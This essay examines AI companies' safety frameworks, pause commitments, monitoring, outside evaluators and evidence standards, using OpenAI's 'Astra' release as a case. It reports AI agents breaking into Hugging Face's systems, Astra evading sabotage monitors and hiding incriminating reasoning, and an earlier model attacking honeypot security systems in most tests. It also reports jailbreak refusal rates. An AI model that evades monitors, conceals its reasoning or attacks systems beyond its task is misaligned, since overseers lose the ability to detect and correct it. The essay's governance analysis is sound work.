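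Anthropic has been open about its reliance on judgement. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. When a test can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, acting as if it might have is a good response.

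Anthropic's first policy shows how hard it is to quantify a safety margin. It called for a buffer so that a model trained at up to six times the scale would still be covered. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer and that its methods couldn't confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it changed the policy.

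### What OpenAI did at a Critical threshold

The release of GPT-6 Astra tested OpenAI's framework at its highest level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, while other work continued.

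The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. By then it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

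On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence for the capability was strong. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known security flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. While taking that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

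A few successes are enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that its safeguards are sufficient is much harder, and OpenAI's evidence for this was thinner. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such attempts with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, and OpenAI adds filters and monitors on top of the model. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't include an estimate of how often an attack would get through all the layers.

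OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It did slow down, and it took precautions before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the September announcement describes safeguards for Astra without setting a general standard for Critical models. The company therefore chose the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough while preparing the release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined safeguards for every stage from research to deployment.

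OpenAI's monitoring of its own research is a better example of a response fixed in advance. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes programs that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

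The rule works only if the monitors notice the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI published these doubts with the release, which is much better than leaving others to discover them.

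### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025, the company could deploy a model that passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework and says the changes are meant to increase transparency and accountability. The new version introduced a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports that quantify the risk of the company's deployed models. In April the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

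In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Both points are reasonable, but being free to pause does not commit Anthropic to a response in advance, and any company has that freedom without a policy. Under the earlier commitment, employees and outsiders at least knew what to expect and could notice if the company broke it. The new reports explain the risk in more detail, but they commit Anthropic to less if the risk is high.

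Competition makes any such promise harder to keep. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These clauses are realistic about the market, but they make part of a company's response depend on what other companies do.

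### What the law requires as evidence

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, came into force in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it also bans misleading statements about compliance. Companies must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The law doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to show that a model is safe enough to release.

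Companies have an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI disputes this reading. The framework lists such safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cyberattacks, but the accompanying risk description refers to models that can also act alone for long periods. A complete rule would have specified whether it covered models without that ability.

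The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for more evidence than California does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company aims to meet both sets of rules. Under the framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, allows for safety margins, and writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold, which is very close to listing each assumption along with what would show it to be false.

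OpenAI also has to decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the justification. The Code calls for independent outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

Published frameworks still mostly lack numbers. OpenAI says its cyber risk tiers are meant to quantify what models can do, but the descriptions contain no rates or scores. Its two frameworks also define harm differently. The governance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone claiming that a risk is acceptable therefore needs to specify which definition they are using.

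### Outside evaluators and ratings

Companies have used outside testers for years, usually for a limited set of tests before a release. In late 2026 they began to give some evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, which publishes its own results, had started to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, which can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

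The first results show the value and limits of this access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

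Readers therefore know that somebody outside the company saw the evidence, which is an improvement on a report that only employees have examined, but they can't check how that person interpreted it. A second evaluator with the same access would help, because two teams could publicly disagree about the hidden evidence without revealing it. Navaie suggests a public log of withheld research material that records why each item is restricted, who approved the restriction and when or under what condition it will be reconsidered. Companies could keep a similar log of the evidence they withhold.

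METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. A company could still end the work by withdrawing that access. Several companies, including Google, shared their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR intends to repeat this exercise at intervals instead of waiting for a model's release, so it can cover models that a company uses only internally. The companies again approved which private information METR could publish.

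A company's internal checks may be less secure. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outside ratings have been low. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. Those grades came before Anthropic's new policy and the release of Astra. The overall grade also combines very different things, so a company could raise it by publishing more documents without making any model safer.

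### Two claims marked against the list

The eight standards can apply to a single claim as well as to a whole framework. One example is the derived claim that a self-driving car travelling at 72 km/h, 40.4 m behind another car at the same speed, won't hit it if both cars brake within stated limits.

The tested example comes from OpenAI, which built "honeypot" tests after the break-in at Hugging Face. The tests gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Suppose somebody uses this result to claim that Astra won't attack other systems when it gets stuck on a task.

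| Standard | Following distance | Astra's honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete claim | Mostly: no probability that the braking limits hold | Partly: no number of tests, rate in real use or confidence in the announcement |
| Listed assumptions | Yes: measurements could refute each one | Partly: OpenAI warns that the tests differ from normal use |
| Hazard analysis | Only one kind of collision | Based mainly on one past incident |
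| Evidence that matches the severity | Strong for the formula, weaker for the braking values | Impossible to judge without the number of tests |
| Step from measurement to claim | Yes: the formula | Missing |
| Recorded doubts | Yes, many from outside researchers | Yes, including a warning OpenAI added after release |
| Independent checking | Yes: it found a missing condition | None reported for this test |
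| Monitoring and response | Partly: monitors can detect a broken assumption, but the maker has to choose the response | Yes: monitors can stop suspicious activity, though they may miss some |

The strength of this result depends on the number of tests. With 100 independent tests, it would support an upper limit of about 3% on Astra's rate of attacks in such tests. With 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%. But even ten tests would have been enough to show that Astra behaves differently from Sol, because a model that attacked 56% of the time would have only about a 1-in-3,700 chance of getting through them without an attack. Showing that a new model is better than the last one can therefore take far fewer tests than showing that it is safe.

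OpenAI partly acknowledged this in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release. The note warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advises readers to consider the result alongside what is known about evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

The derived claim does better on most of the list, but that doesn't make a car with worn tyres safe on a real road. The table is therefore more useful for finding the weakest part of each claim than for counting how many standards it meets.

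### Whether checklists reward paperwork

Safety engineers have good reason to worry about lists like this one, because a company can write something under every heading and still be unsafe, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. If regulators reward complete documents, companies will hire people who are good at writing them.

Navaie proposes seven measures to make empty compliance risky, including random checks of published materials, a public place to report errors, and a lottery that selects important claims for independent verification. Suppose the lottery selects one claim in five and checkers detect 80% of the empty claims selected. Each empty claim then has a 16% chance of exposure, and someone who makes ten has only about a 17% chance that none is exposed (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17).

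This works well for researchers who publish many papers, but less well for an AI company that releases a few major models a year, because one empty claim about one model may be enough to cause a disaster. Before each major release, an outside team should check every important claim, and someone should have the power to delay the release if the team finds a serious gap.

Reviewers can also ask for checks that are hard to fake, such as disconnecting a chatbot's filter instead of reading the procedure for it. The standards are most useful when each leads to a check like this. Reviewers should be able to use a list of assumptions to decide what to measure and a list of doubts to find things to attack.

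A company that pays for hostile testing may also fall behind rivals that don't. Navaie suggests that journals could require such checks, that funders could spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute important claims, and that regulators could write the requirements into existing rules. Regulation matters most for companies, because they can release a model without publishing in a journal or receiving a grant.

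Nobody has yet shown that meeting these standards leads to fewer accidents. Navaie acknowledges that his code is also untested in this way, and proposes comparing similar papers with high and low scores to see which hold up better. Regulators could similarly grade companies' frameworks now and compare the grades with the incidents those companies report over the next few years. They would have to adjust for differences in monitoring, because companies that monitor better will also find more incidents to report.
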